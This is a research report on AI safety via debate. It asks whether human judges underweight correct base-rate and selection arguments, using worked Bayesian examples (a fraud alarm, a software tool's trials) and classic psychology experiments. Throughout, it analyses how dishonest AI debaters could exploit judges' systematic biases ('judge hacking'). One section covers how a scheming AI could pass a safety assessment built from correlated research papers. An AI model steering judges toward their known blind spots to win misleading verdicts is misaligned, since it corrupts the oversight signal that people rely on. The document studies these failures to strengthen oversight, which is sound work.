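# Do human judges in AI debates undervalue correct base-rate and selection arguments?

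## Debate, base rates and selected evidence

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), a paper from OpenAI, proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than the people overseeing them. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, a less expert judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and training rewards the winner's arguments. The method assumes that a human judge who could not have found the correct answer alone can still tell which side argued better.

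Judges may find it hard to recognise some correct arguments as good, including base-rate and selection arguments. A base-rate argument relies on how common something is in general, before anyone looks at the particular case. In a selection argument, a debater points out that evidence proves less than it seems to, or something different, because of how someone chose it. Both kinds of argument are abstract, and the other side will often have something more concrete, such as a person, an incident or a document. If human judges give these arguments too little weight, AI systems that learn from their verdicts will learn to favour good stories over correct statistical reasoning.

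### How a debate produces a training signal

In the 2018 procedure, two systems receive a question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a judge then reads the whole exchange and decides who won. Each system is trained to maximise its chance of winning, so one side's gain is the other's loss. In the original version, both systems may give the same answer, but many later experiments assign the correct answer to one debater, called the honest debater, and an incorrect answer to the other. Researchers can then count how often the judge picks the correct answer.

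Irving and colleagues gave the example of two AI systems debating where someone should go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The debaters have narrowed the dispute to one point, so the judge need not compare everything about the two places. Irving and colleagues hoped that a liar would eventually have to defend a claim that the judge can see is false. Their central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they said that only experiment could show whether this holds in a given setting.

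Disputes about base rates and selection fit this design poorly, since every statement in them may be true. Debaters can agree that an incident happened or that a document is genuine, but disagree about how much it proves. Irving and colleagues recognized part of this problem. Their rules let a debater win by refuting a single point, which makes little sense when an opponent has combined several weak pieces of evidence into a strong case. They suggested making debaters state their confidence in each point, and added that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

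Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge questions it. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues gave the consultant the correct or the incorrect answer with equal probability, to imitate a bad case of ordinary training from human feedback, where the people rating an AI's answers cannot tell right from wrong. Nobody in a consultancy has a reason to mention an inconvenient base rate or the evidence that the consultant left out, so the judge has to think of asking. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) recounts that in human consultancies Julian Michael and colleagues ran in 2023, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. A debate adds an opponent who gains by raising such points, but the judge must still give those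 points enough weight.

In debate training, the verdict sets the reward. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) sampled a verdict from a weaker model eight times and gave each side its share of the votes as a reward, so a side with six votes received 0.75 and the other received 0.25. Human verdicts are far more expensive, so Irving and colleagues proposed training a separate model to predict them and judge most of the debates. A habit of the human judges would then also affect the verdicts in debates that no person reads.

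Judges' random errors largely average out over many verdicts, but a consistent bias does not. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists limited attention, cognitive biases and flawed reasoning among the ways people could introduce systematic error into a training signal. AI systems may then learn to exploit such errors, which Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) call judge hacking in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

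Irving and Askell (2019) raised the question about statistics in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, soon after debate was proposed. They likened debate to an amplifier of a judge's strengths or weaknesses, and called for experiments with people as both debaters and the judge. One optional criterion they gave for choosing test questions concerned known biases. Under it, they asked whether debates on statistical or probabilistic questions make it too easy to lie with statistics, and left the answer to experiment. Their wording suggests a dishonest debater who uses statistics to mislead the judge. It is just as troubling if an honest debater presents correct statistics and the judge is unmoved. The two problems are connected, because a judge who has learned to be wary of statistics will also discount correct ones.

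### The flagged transaction

Suppose a company has 1,000 transactions, and 20 of them are fraudulent. An automatic alarm flags 18 of the 20 fraudulent transactions and 49 of the 980 honest ones. So 18 of the 67 flagged transactions, or 27%, are fraudulent.

Two AI systems now debate whether a flagged transaction is more likely than not to be fraudulent. The correct answer is no. The dishonest debater describes one flagged payment to the judge in detail. The supplier's address was an empty office, the invoices were numbered consecutively, and the manager who approved them has since disappeared. The debater adds that the alarm caught this payment and catches nine frauds in ten. All of this is true. The honest debater replies that 49 of the 67 flagged transactions were not fraudulent.

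Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the right answer most simply in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The base rate gives the prior odds of fraud, which are 1:49 with 20 frauds to 980 honest transactions. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if one answer is true than if the other is. The alarm flags 90% of frauds and 5% of honest transactions, so the ratio is 18. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of 18:49 that a flagged transaction is fraudulent, which is again 18 cases in 67.

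To describe a judge who departs from the rule, researchers often use a model that the economist David Grether published in 1980. It raises each term to a power:

posterior odds = (prior odds)^β × (likelihood ratio)^α

Both powers equal 1 for a judge who follows Bayes' rule. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) applies the model, using a β below 1 to represent base-rate neglect. Taking logarithms turns the powers into multipliers, so β can be read as a prior weight, meaning the influence the judge gives the base rate as a share of the influence it should have.

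A judge with a prior weight of 0 ignores the base rate, so the odds are 18:1 and the judge puts the chance of fraud at 95%. A judge with a prior weight of one half replaces 49 with its square root, 7, which makes the odds 18:7 and the chance of fraud 72%. This judge takes the honest debater's point seriously and ends up well below 95%, but still votes for the wrong side.

The judge reaches the correct verdict only if the prior weight is above about 0.74. A judge who gives the base rate nearly three quarters of the weight it deserves can therefore still side with the storyteller over the honest debater. The threshold depends on the case. If the alarm were weaker, with a likelihood ratio of 5, a prior weight of 0.42 would be enough for the correct verdict. So we can't tell how many debates people would get wrong just from how much they neglect base rates on average.

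A weight of one half on the base rate is realistic. *The Surprising Benefits of Base Rate Neglect in Robust Aggregation* (2024) reports an average weight of about 0.45, on a scale where 0 is complete neglect, and *Belief Bias Identification* (2024) reports an estimate of 0.68. At either weight, the judge would decide this case against the honest debater. However, neither experiment had a debater stressing the base rate to participants, and debate is supposed to supply that reminder.

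A single answer also doesn't show which mistake the judge made. A judge who gives the base rate its full weight but overrates the alarm, with an α of about 1.67, arrives at the same 72%. This is plausible, since *Belief Bias Identification* estimates the weight on the evidence at 2.2, more than double what it should be. *Two base rates, two weights* (2026) notes that the opposite error is ambiguous in the same way, since people who revise their opinions too little may be overweighting the prior or underweighting the evidence. To tell the two apart, an experiment has to vary the base rate and the evidence separately.

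### Five successes

The second example concerns a software tool that succeeds in either 80% or 20% of trials, and the debaters disagree about which. The debater arguing for 80% shows the judge records of five trials, all successes.

If those five trials are a random sample, they are strong evidence for the first answer. Each success is four times as probable under the first answer as under the second, so the five together favour the first by 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1. But if the debater searched through 100 trials and picked out five successes, the records barely favour the first answer. A tool that works 20% of the time will produce about 20 successes in 100 trials, with roughly a four in a million chance of fewer than five, so the debater could almost certainly have found five successes whichever answer was true.

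Between these extremes, the strength of the evidence depends on how many trials the debater had to choose from:

| Trials to choose from | Chance of at least five successes if the rate is 80% | Chance if the rate is 20% | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 0.03% | 1,024 |
| 10 | 99% | 3% | 30 |
| 20 | almost 100% | 37% | 2.7 |
| 100 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 1.000004 |

The five records look the same in every row. The rows differ in a number that the records don't show. A judge who treats chosen evidence as a random draw, an error known as selection neglect, will interpret the last row as if it were the first. In a debate, the judge would normally learn that number only from one of the debaters.

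Debaters ordinarily select evidence this way when arguing a side. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) instructed both debaters in their detective-story debates to open with preselected facts that favoured their own suspect. An honest debater can't correct for this by selecting opposing examples, because five failures would be equally easy to find whether the tool failed in 80 trials or in 20. Only the full count or a new random sample would settle the matter. By itself, the selection argument cancels the opponent's evidence and returns the judge to the prior odds, so the judge may feel that they have lost evidence and received nothing in its place.

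An early experiment suggests that selected evidence need not mislead a judge, even one that cannot allow for the selection. Irving and colleagues trained an image classifier to recognise handwritten digits from six bright pixels picked at random. They then used it to judge debates in which the two sides chose the pixels, though it had no way to take that into account. The classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time on random pixels, while the honest side won 88.9% of the debates when each side had to commit to a digit in advance. The pixels chosen by two well-matched opponents were more useful to the classifier than random ones.

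The successful lies were concentrated on the digits 8 and 9, probably because the rules let debaters reveal only bright pixels. An honest debater could not point to a dark spot where an 8 would have a stroke. An honest debater has a similar problem with the tool's unseen trials whenever the format offers no way to show what the opponent left out.

### What counts as undervaluing

A judge undervalues an argument by giving it less weight than it deserves. In the two examples, the numbers are complete, so Bayes' rule determines the right weight. A judge who hears the audit's counts, understands and believes them, and still answers 72% has undervalued them.

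How much weight an argument deserves also depends on the other evidence. The empty office belonged to a different transaction, and any alarm that catches some frauds will supply similar stories. If the debater had instead described suspicious details of the disputed transaction, and such details were three times as common among flagged frauds as among flagged honest payments, the odds of fraud would have risen to 54:49, or 52%, and a judge would have been right to side with that debater.

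Misunderstanding a figure is a different failure from giving it too little weight, and a judge who understands it may still underweight it. A judge may hear that the alarm catches 18 of 20 frauds and conclude that 90% of flagged transactions are fraudulent, which confuses the share of frauds that the alarm flags with the share of flags that are frauds. Irving and Askell described an informal debate on theoretical computer science in which a layperson misread the question and picked the lying debater, and the honest debater never noticed the misreading. In their next debate they let a judge ask questions throughout, and all the judges picked the right side. They also mention that frequentist phrasing, such as 18 of 67 in place of a percentage, may reduce known biases.

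Distrust is harder to distinguish from undervaluing because it can be reasonable. The judge cannot inspect the 1,000 transactions, and the figure of 20 frauds comes from a system trained to win. Distrust may remain even if the opponent accepts the figure; Irving and colleagues worried about arguments whose premises both debaters accept but the judge does not. Suppose the judge thinks the fraud rate is equally likely to be 2%, as stated, or 20%. The average is 11%, and Bayes' rule then gives a 69% chance that a flagged transaction is fraudulent. This judge has reasoned correctly but reaches almost the same answer as the judge who half-neglected the base rate.

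A judge who rules against the honest debater may have missed the point of a figure, doubted it or given it too little weight, and the verdict alone doesn't show which. An experimenter can separate these cases by asking judges to restate the figure and say how far they trust it, or by vouching for the figure so that judges have little reason to doubt it. In training on verdicts alone, the honest debater loses the same reward in all three cases.

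## What theory predicts when a judge errs systematically

The claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie depends on consistency. A liar has to make every answer fit a false account, while the opponent needs to find only one that doesn't fit. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes two people arguing over whether a photograph shows a dog or a cat. Both can see the photograph, but the judge sees only the rectangles they draw on it and, at the end, one pixel from each debater. The liar calls part of a dog's floppy ear a cat's pointed ear. The honest debater replies that part of the head would then have to be where there is brick. The liar says the ear is sticking out from behind the bricks, the honest debater shows that there is no edge where the bricks would end, and the liar resigns. Honest debaters won most of these games in informal play, though Irving and Askell weren't sure the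 result would carry over to AI systems.

Anyone can see that a patch of brick is not a cat's head, but other flaws are harder to see, and Liu and colleagues note that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one. In the audit example, the dishonest debater's facts are all true, and the flaw is in the conclusion drawn from them. The honest debater can try to make that conclusion checkable by asking how many of the 67 flagged transactions were fraudulent. If the opponent gives the true answer, 18, they concede that most were not fraudulent, and if they claim a majority, meaning any number above 33, they contradict the audit. The dishonest debater can still answer that this payment is unlike the other 66, and the judge then has to weigh the details of this payment against the fraud rate among flagged transactions.

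Irving and Askell described two kinds of judge. One is biased but willing to adjust when a debater reveals the bias, so debates before this judge could end up unbiased. The other accepts misleading evidence that fits an existing belief and resists arguments against it, so the best way to win is to be convincing and wrong. Irving and Askell suggested that debate works for judges above some threshold of ability and fails for judges below it. They called the threshold only an intuition, but we can calculate it for base rates. They also wrote that the range in between might be very wide, or that the threshold might vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them.

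### Where the verdict turns

The audit's threshold of about 0.74 follows from the judge's odds of fraud. For a judge who weighs the alarm correctly and has a prior weight of β, these are:

18 / 49^β

The judge votes for fraud when this is above 1, so the verdict turns where 49^β equals 18. Taking logarithms gives:

β = ln 18 / ln 49 = 2.89 / 3.89 ≈ 0.74

The honest debater wins only by raising the judge above that point. Suppose the judge starts at 0.45, close to one of the laboratory averages, and a good rebuttal raises this to 0.70. The judge's estimate of the chance of fraud falls from 76% to 54%. Despite this large improvement, the vote stays the same and the honest debater gets no reward.

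Over many judges the change is more gradual, because judges differ. If their prior weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, the honest debater wins 7% of the votes when the average weight is 0.45, 42% when it is 0.70 and 61% when it is 0.80. At 0.70 the training signal still favours the dishonest debater, and a majority vote would strengthen that bias, because majority voting amplifies a slight lean in either direction.

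In general the threshold is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio divided by the logarithm of the base-rate odds against fraud, so it varies from question to question, as Irving and Askell feared. With an alarm that has a likelihood ratio of 40 to 1 for fraud, the true chance of fraud is 45% and the judge needs a prior weight of 0.95. The required weight approaches 1 as the true chance of fraud approaches 50%.

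All this assumes that the judge weighs the alarm correctly. A judge who gives the alarm a weight of α must give the base rate a weight above 0.74 × α to reach the right verdict. That threshold passes 1 when α reaches about 1.35, and beyond that the honest debater loses even if the judge weighs the base rate correctly. *Belief Bias Identification* estimates α at 2.2, which means the judge would have to overweight the base rate by 63% to reach the right verdict. Against such a judge, an honest debater would do better to attack the alarm, for instance by emphasizing its 49 false alarms, than to keep repeating that fraud is rare.

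The honest debater can also win without citing the base rate. A judge with a prior weight of one half puts the odds of fraud at 18 to 7. A single verified fact about the disputed payment would reverse the judge's vote if it were more than 2.6 times as common among honest flagged payments as among fraudulent ones. A debater trained to win may therefore learn to look for such facts and stop mentioning base rates. This does no harm when such facts exist, but in many cases the base rate is the only evidence the honest side has.

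### When the judge should doubt the figure

So far the judge has believed the audit. A judge who cannot check a figure may be right to give it less weight, or none.

The judge in the earlier example thinks before the debate that the fraud rate is equally likely to be 2% or 20%. The debater arguing that the payment is honest says the rate is 2%. If that debater would say this whatever the true rate, the statement is equally probable under both rates, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the judge should still think the two rates are equally likely. The judge's estimate of the chance of fraud stays at 69%, and the judge is right to vote against the debater, even though the debater is telling the truth.

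This result holds even if the judge only partly distrusts the debater. Suppose the debater always reports a rate of 2% when that is the true rate, and reports 2% with probability q when the true rate is 20%. The judge should side with the debater only if q is below about 0.22. A judge who thinks a system trained to win would invent the 2% figure one time in four when the true rate is 20% therefore has good reason to rule against the debater.

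An opponent who knows that the rate is really 20% gains by saying so. If the opponent accepts the 2%, that is some evidence that the figure is correct. But this works only if making a false objection hurts the opponent's case. An opponent who would dispute every inconvenient figure leaves the judge with two equally uninformative assertions. Irving and Askell compare this to debating a coin flip that only the debaters have seen. They conclude that a useful debate needs some facts that the judge can recognise as true or look up.

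Even a small check can be enough. Suppose the judge picks ten transactions at random and has them investigated, and none is fraudulent. That happens 82% of the time if the fraud rate is 2% and 11% of the time if it is 20%. The judge should then be 88% sure of the lower rate, which lowers the chance that the flagged payment is fraudulent to 43%. The judge has to make the draw, because ten honest transactions picked by a debater would be almost no evidence when there are at least 800 to choose from at either rate.

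*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a study of debates about code and logic, makes a similar distinction between judges who treat a critique as a chance to check something and judges who treat it as testimony.

### When the debaters choose the evidence

The economists Milgrom and Roberts (1985) studied a similar problem in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*. They asked whether competition between parties who want to influence a decision brings out all the relevant information. In their analysis, the decision maker can verify the information the parties provide, so the danger is that they leave something out.

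Their first finding is that a decision maker may not need competition if they are strategically sophisticated and well informed about both the relevant variables and what the parties want. In the software example, suppose a judge hears only from the debater arguing for an 80% success rate, and knows that this debater holds the records of 100 trials. The judge can treat every record the debater doesn't show as a failure. Showing five successes would then suggest a rate of 5 out of 100, so a debater who has 80 successes will want to show all 80. This works only because the judge knows how many trials there were and the debater has time to show the successes.

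Suspicion doesn't always protect a judge who hears only one side. Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, and a prosecutor can choose which test to run. The prosecutor picks one that comes back positive for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A judge who convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence will convict 60 people, half of them innocent. This happens even though the judge knows how the test works and why the prosecutor chose it, and reasons correctly. The same can happen in consultancy, but in a debate an opponent could ask for a second test that separates the guilty from the innocent.

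Milgrom and Roberts also found that competition is not generally sufficient when the decision maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed. But it can reduce or remove the need for sophistication and prior knowledge if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Debate is close to the best case because the two sides' interests are exactly opposed. With 80 successes in 100 trials, one side has a reason to show the 80 successes and the other the 20 failures, so a judge who has never thought about selection can count both.

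Competition between debaters helps more with selection than with base rates, because it gets the facts to the judge but leaves the judge to weigh them. In the audit, a judge with a prior weight of one half hears every number and still reaches the wrong verdict.

Competition between debaters also needs time to work. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a mathematical model in which each side makes N arguments, and each argument reveals one feature of the world, such as a pixel of an image. They assume that debaters never lie, because lying doesn't help if the opponent can point out the lie and the judge can test and punish it. At the end, the judge forms a belief from the revealed features, and each debater does better the closer its answer is to that belief.

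The judge in this model starts from the true prior and updates correctly on each revealed feature, but it ignores why a debater chose to reveal that feature and not another. Its belief is the average answer over all the worlds in which the revealed features have those values, as if the features had been revealed at random. In this report's terms, the judge has a prior weight of 1 and complete selection neglect.

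Kovařík and Carey worked out what happens when the features are independent pieces of evidence about the answer. Each debater presents its strongest evidence first, and on the log-odds scale everything adds up:

final belief = prior + evidence shown for the answer − evidence shown against it

The judge's error is the difference between the evidence each side had left to show. In the software example, each success multiplies the odds of the 80% rate by 4 and each failure divides them by 4. Suppose the tool succeeded in 80 of the 100 trials and the judge starts at even odds. A judge who saw the complete record would reach odds of 4⁶⁰ to 1 for the right answer. With five turns each, the honest side shows five successes, the dishonest side shows five failures, and the judge ends at even odds. The result is the same for any number of turns up to 20, when the dishonest side runs out of failures.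 If it then fills its remaining turns with irrelevant material, the odds for the right answer are 4 to 1 at 21 turns each and 1,024 to 1 at 25.

A person could make the point faster by saying that 80 of the 100 trials succeeded. The debaters in the model can't say this because they can only reveal one trial at a time. The model therefore includes selected evidence but no selection arguments. Kovařík and Carey list high-level claims like this among the likely improvements to debate. An opponent who disputes the total can name a trial the debater counted wrongly, and the judge needs to check only that trial.

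They left biased judges to future work and suggested giving the judge a wrong prior to see how much goes wrong. Base-rate neglect can be modeled this way. Because evidence adds in log odds, a judge who gives the base rate half its weight is off by the same amount however long the debate lasts. In the audit, this judge overestimates the odds of fraud by a factor of 7 from the first statement to the last. A longer debate helps the honest side only if that side has more case evidence than its opponent.

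Short debates are also vulnerable to what Kovařík and Carey call distracting evidence. A dishonest debater reveals an unlikely problem with the correct answer, and the honest debater has to spend a turn revealing the equally unlikely fact that resolves it. Enough of these problems can use up the whole debate. In the audit, the honest debater might have to explain both the empty office and the missing manager, and each reply would leave less room to argue from the base rate. Kovařík and Carey constructed their examples as worst cases but warned that such behaviour might become normal with a biased judge.

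### A judge who is wrong about a few questions

A different approach is to accept that the judge makes systematic errors and look for a protocol that works despite them. One proposal starts from a procedure that would take far too much work to run, which splits a problem into smaller and smaller questions until people can answer each one directly. Debate shortens this procedure because the debaters follow only the line of questions they disagree about. Where people are consistently wrong about a question, the procedure has to reach its conclusion through other questions.

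The proposal treats the human as an oracle, a source that the procedure can consult but not look inside. It assumes that the oracle is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions and that nobody knows which ones. The debate then runs as follows:

1. One debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it.
2. Bob chooses a rule that marks certain questions as ones the human gets wrong. The rule may mark no more than a fraction ε of all questions.
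3. Whenever the debate puts a marked question to the human, Bob may replace the human's answer with any answer at all.
4. Alice wins only if her argument survives these replacements.

If both debaters are as capable as possible, Alice can win exactly when some argument for her statement holds up against errors in any fraction ε of the questions. Suppose she can prove her point in three separate ways, each relying on a different 0.5% of questions. Bob can defeat two of the proofs if ε is 1%, leaving the third, but he can defeat all three if ε is 1.5%.

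Nobody could write out Bob's rule in full, because it has to cover every possible question. The proposal is therefore to save a copy of Bob at the start and ask the copy whether it would reject each question as it comes up. The copy returns to its saved state after every answer, so it can't adapt to the debate. Testing the copy on a random sample of questions shows whether it rejects too many. But the copy has to think out a great deal in advance, which may be too hard.

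The proposal doesn't specify which questions ε refers to. People might be right about 99% of ordinary questions, but trained debaters won't ask ordinary questions. Suppose people err only when weighing a base rate against case evidence, and such questions make up 1% of ordinary ones. If dishonest debaters learn to steer half of all debates towards these questions, the same people will give the wrong verdict half the time. Researchers can observe which questions trained debaters steer towards, but they may not know the distribution of ordinary questions, and a low error rate on that distribution guarantees little.

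In this case an ε of 1%, measured on ordinary questions, would let Bob reject every base-rate question. If Alice falsely claims that the flagged payment is probably fraudulent, Bob can correct the judge's answer about the base rate, and Alice loses. But if Alice truthfully claims that the payment is probably honest, her case depends on the base rate, and Bob can reject that question too. The protocol stops false claims but also blocks true ones, so a loss for Alice means only that she has not established her claim.

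Choosing ε is also difficult, because many important questions have no answer key to check people's answers against. Larger teams of experts with more time could supply better answers for some of them. Otherwise, researchers could raise ε until the protocol stops making progress on some useful task, then lower it a little. This gives roughly the largest ε at which the protocol still makes progress, which may be smaller than the true error rate.

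### When the location of the error is known

The ε model applies when we don't know which questions the judge will get wrong. Base-rate neglect is a known error that people make on a recognisable kind of question, so it should be easier to work around.

The most direct way is to ask the judge only for the separate numbers. The debaters could argue about how many frauds there were, how many of them the alarm caught and how many honest transactions it flagged, and the judge would rule on each. A computer would then combine the numbers, so the weight the judge gives the base rate would not affect the result.

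Another option is to correct the verdicts afterwards. If judges are known to give the prior a weight of one half, dividing their odds of fraud by 7 restores the correct odds of 18 to 49. But if the estimated weight is wrong, the correction can turn a right verdict into a wrong one. Suppose the alarm favours fraud by 60 to 1, so the true probability of fraud is 55%. A judge whose prior weight is actually 0.68 would put it at 81%, and the correction would lower that to 38%. A dishonest debater could learn to look for cases like this one.

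Both methods need someone to notice that a question involves a base rate and to decide which base rate applies. The rate of fraud among all transactions may differ from the rate among payments to new suppliers, and the debaters will disagree about which group the payment belongs to. Splitting the question up doesn't remove that disagreement, which is a matter of judgement, but it does give the judge a narrower question to answer.

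Selection neglect is harder to correct than base-rate neglect, though equally well known, because the judge may never learn how many trials the debater had to choose from. Adjusting the judge's verdict cannot supply that number, so the debate's rules would have to require debaters to disclose it or let the judge draw the sample.

### Judge hacking and correlated evidence

These results all suggest that a judge's average accuracy is a poor guide to how well debate training will go. According to Carro and colleagues, Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues made this argument about judge hacking in 2026, showing that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. On their account, a judge must be reliable in the worst case, across all the claims a debater could steer towards. A judge who neglects base rates only in rare situations may do well on random test questions and still fail in training,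 because the debaters will make those situations common. Voudouris and colleagues suggest that diverse juries may reduce the problem unless the jurors share a bias. Kenton and colleagues, who trained debaters against a model judge, also think that debaters will hack the judge by default under current methods unless the rules restrict them.

Debate may struggle even when the judge gets every individual question right. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider how people would decide whether a new AI system is safe to deploy if other AI systems had done most of the safety research. They imagine ten research papers, each giving evidence that the new system is not scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of its own). Together, the papers make scheming very unlikely if they are independent, but the true probability is much higher if all ten share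 a false assumption.

As an invented example, suppose each paper is certain to report a good result if the system is safe and has a 50% chance of doing so if the system is scheming. Ten independent good results then favour safety by 1,024 to 1. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is wrong, in which case all ten papers report good results either way. The same ten results then favour safety by only about 10 to 1, even though no individual paper contains a mistake.

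An honest debater who points this out is making an argument much like a selection argument. The evidence is genuine but proves less than it seems to because of how it came about. A judge who only counts good results will miss this, as will the judge in Kovařík and Carey's simplest case, which assumes independence. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing debate protocols don't handle the problem satisfactorily. Debate breaks a claim into steps that combine by deduction, so checking the disputed step settles the whole claim. A safety assessment instead combines probabilities that depend on one another in complicated ways, and papers can be dependent as a group even when no two of them are.

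They add that some of the smaller questions would still require judgement, such as how relevant a particular experiment is to whether the system is scheming. The judge could ask an AI system to pick out a few key papers, which would leave fewer connections to track. But the judge would then have to trust that system's choice, and would again be relying on evidence that someone else selected.

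## Laboratory experiments on base rates

How often an honest debater loses in cases like the audit depends on how much weight people give a base rate. Psychologists have studied this since the early 1970s, usually by giving one person a base rate and some evidence about a case in writing, then asking for a probability. The answers range from ignoring the base rate completely to using it almost fully. The differences between tasks matter more to a debater than any single average, because a debater has some control over how the judge sees the numbers.

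### Engineers, lawyers and cabs

In *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), Kahneman and Tversky told 85 people that psychologists had written short descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. They told another 86 people that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups then read the same five descriptions, supposedly drawn at random, and estimated the probability that each man was an engineer. One described Jack, a careful father of four who liked carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

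Each description has the same likelihood ratio for both groups, so the ratio cancels when we compare their odds. The second group's odds should therefore be higher than the first group's by a factor of (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or 5.44. If the first group should assign a description 50%, the second should assign it 84%. The two groups' actual averages were 50% and 55%, so the odds rose by a factor of only about 1.2, which corresponds to a prior weight of roughly 0.12.

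The participants did understand the base rate. When Kahneman and Tversky asked about a man they knew nothing about, the two groups correctly answered 30% and 70%. But one of the five descriptions, of a man called Dick, was written to reveal nothing about his profession. It said only that he was 30, married, able, motivated and popular with his colleagues. The median answer in both groups was 50%. If judges in a debate behave the same way, a dishonest debater could displace a base rate with uninformative details about the case.

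Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people judge how closely a description resembles a typical engineer and report that as a probability. In a related experiment, 114 psychology graduate students read a personality sketch of a student called Tom W. and ranked nine fields by how likely he was to be studying them. Their ranking almost matched that of a second group, who had judged only how similar he was to the students in each field (a correlation of 0.97). More than 95% of the graduate students thought he was more likely to be in computer science than in the humanities or education, although a third group had estimated that humanities and education together had about three times as many students as computer science.

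The graduate students had little faith in the kind of psychological test that produced the sketch. Their median estimate was that such tests would identify the right field 23% of the time. In a further experiment, Kahneman and Tversky told one group that predictions from such sketches were right 55% of the time and another group that they were right 27% of the time. The second group was less confident, but its rankings were no closer to the base rates. An honest debater who discredits the opponent's evidence may therefore make the judge less sure of the opponent's story, yet the judge may still rely on it.

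The other classic experiment concerns a hit-and-run accident at night. In the city, 85% of the cabs are Blue and 15% are Green. A witness says the cab was Green, and a court finds that the witness identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time. Out of every 100 cabs, the witness would call 12 of the 15 Green cabs and 17 of the 85 Blue cabs Green. So when the witness says Green, the chance that the cab was Green is 12 in 29, or 41%.

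Bar-Hillel (1977), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, gave this problem to 52 people. The median answer was 80%, which is the witness's accuracy and ignores the base rate, and 36% of participants gave exactly that answer. Only about 10% came near the correct answer of 41%. In a debate about whether the cab was Green, a judge would need a prior weight above about 0.80 to reach the right verdict, and the median participant's was zero. Researchers had already tested many variations of the problem on about 350 people, changing the order of the information, having the witness name the more common colour, and replacing the figures with phrases such as "most of the cabs". The typical answer still followed the witness.

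An answer of 80% may not always be a mistake. A witness who knows that most cabs are Blue may need a clearer view before calling one Green, in which case the report already reflects the base rate. Birnbaum made this argument in 1983 and calculated that the accuracy of such a witness's reports would stay near 80% over a wide range of base rates. A debate judge could reasonably wonder whether an expert's opinion also reflects the base rate already. The argument doesn't apply to an automatic alarm with fixed error rates, because the alarm doesn't adjust to the base rate.

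### Relevance and causes

One explanation for these results is that base rates are remote and abstract while case evidence is vivid and concrete. Bar-Hillel thought this couldn't be the whole story. In another of her problems, the suicide rate among young adults was three times as high for single people as for married people, and 80% of young adults were married. She asked how many of 100 suicides would be single people. The correct answer is 43. The median answer was 75, which ignores the share of young adults who were married, even though both pieces of information were abstract statistics about a population.

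People who neglect base rates can still combine two uncertain sources. Bar-Hillel added a second witness to the cab problem, who was right 70% of the time and said that the cab was Blue. All but one of 27 participants gave answers between 50% and 60%, about midway between what each witness implied alone. The correct answer was 23%. The participants had weighed one witness against the other and left out the base rate. An honest debater may therefore find it easier to persuade a judge with rival evidence about the case, where such evidence exists, than with a base rate.

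Bar-Hillel's explanation was that people rank information by how relevant it seems and let the more relevant kind dominate. In her account, information about the particular case usually seems more relevant than information about cases in general, and a statistic that suggests a cause seems more relevant than one that doesn't. People combine two items only when both seem about equally relevant. *The base-rate fallacy in probability judgments* (1980), the published version of her study, repeats this conclusion.

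To test this, she kept the numbers from the cab problem and changed the story. A pumping station has two motors, and motor A has caused 85% of past breakdowns and motor B 15%. After a new breakdown, a device that is right 80% of the time points to B. Here the base rate is evidence that A is in worse condition. When 39 people estimated the probability that B was responsible, their median answer was 40%, almost exactly right. But the medians across five stories of this type ranged from 38% to 75%, so a causal base rate helped much more in some stories than in others.

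People also gave the base rate more weight when the case evidence seemed less relevant. In another version, the victim never saw the cab's colour but heard an intercom, which 80% of Green cabs and 20% of Blue cabs had. This evidence was exactly as strong as the witness's report but did not directly identify a colour, and the median estimate fell to 48%.

In the doctoral thesis *The Role of Temporal Factors and Prior Knowledge in Causal Learning*, Krynski (2006) argued instead that people reason by building a model of what causes what, and struggle when a statistic has no place in that model. In problems about cancer screening, people know that cancer causes positive mammograms, but they have no obvious place for the false-positive rate because the problem gives no cause for false positives.

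Krynski therefore gave people a cause for the false positives. In the ordinary version of the problem, 2% of women had breast cancer and most of them tested positive, as did 6% of women without cancer. In the other version, that 6% had a harmless cyst that looks like a tumour on an X-ray. In both versions, a woman who tests positive has about a 25% chance of having cancer. Of the 76 people who read the ordinary version, 16 got this right and 19 gave answers typical of base-rate neglect. Of the 79 who read about the cyst, 31 got it right and 3 gave answers typical of base-rate neglect.

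In a second experiment with drier wording and harder arithmetic, correct answers rose from 4 of 29 to 11 of 30. Krynski also rewrote the cab problem so that faded paint, not the witness's eyesight, caused the errors, and correct answers rose from 2 of 23 to 11 of 24. These counts probably understate how many participants would have reached the right verdict in a debate, since a judge only has to see that the answer is below 50%.

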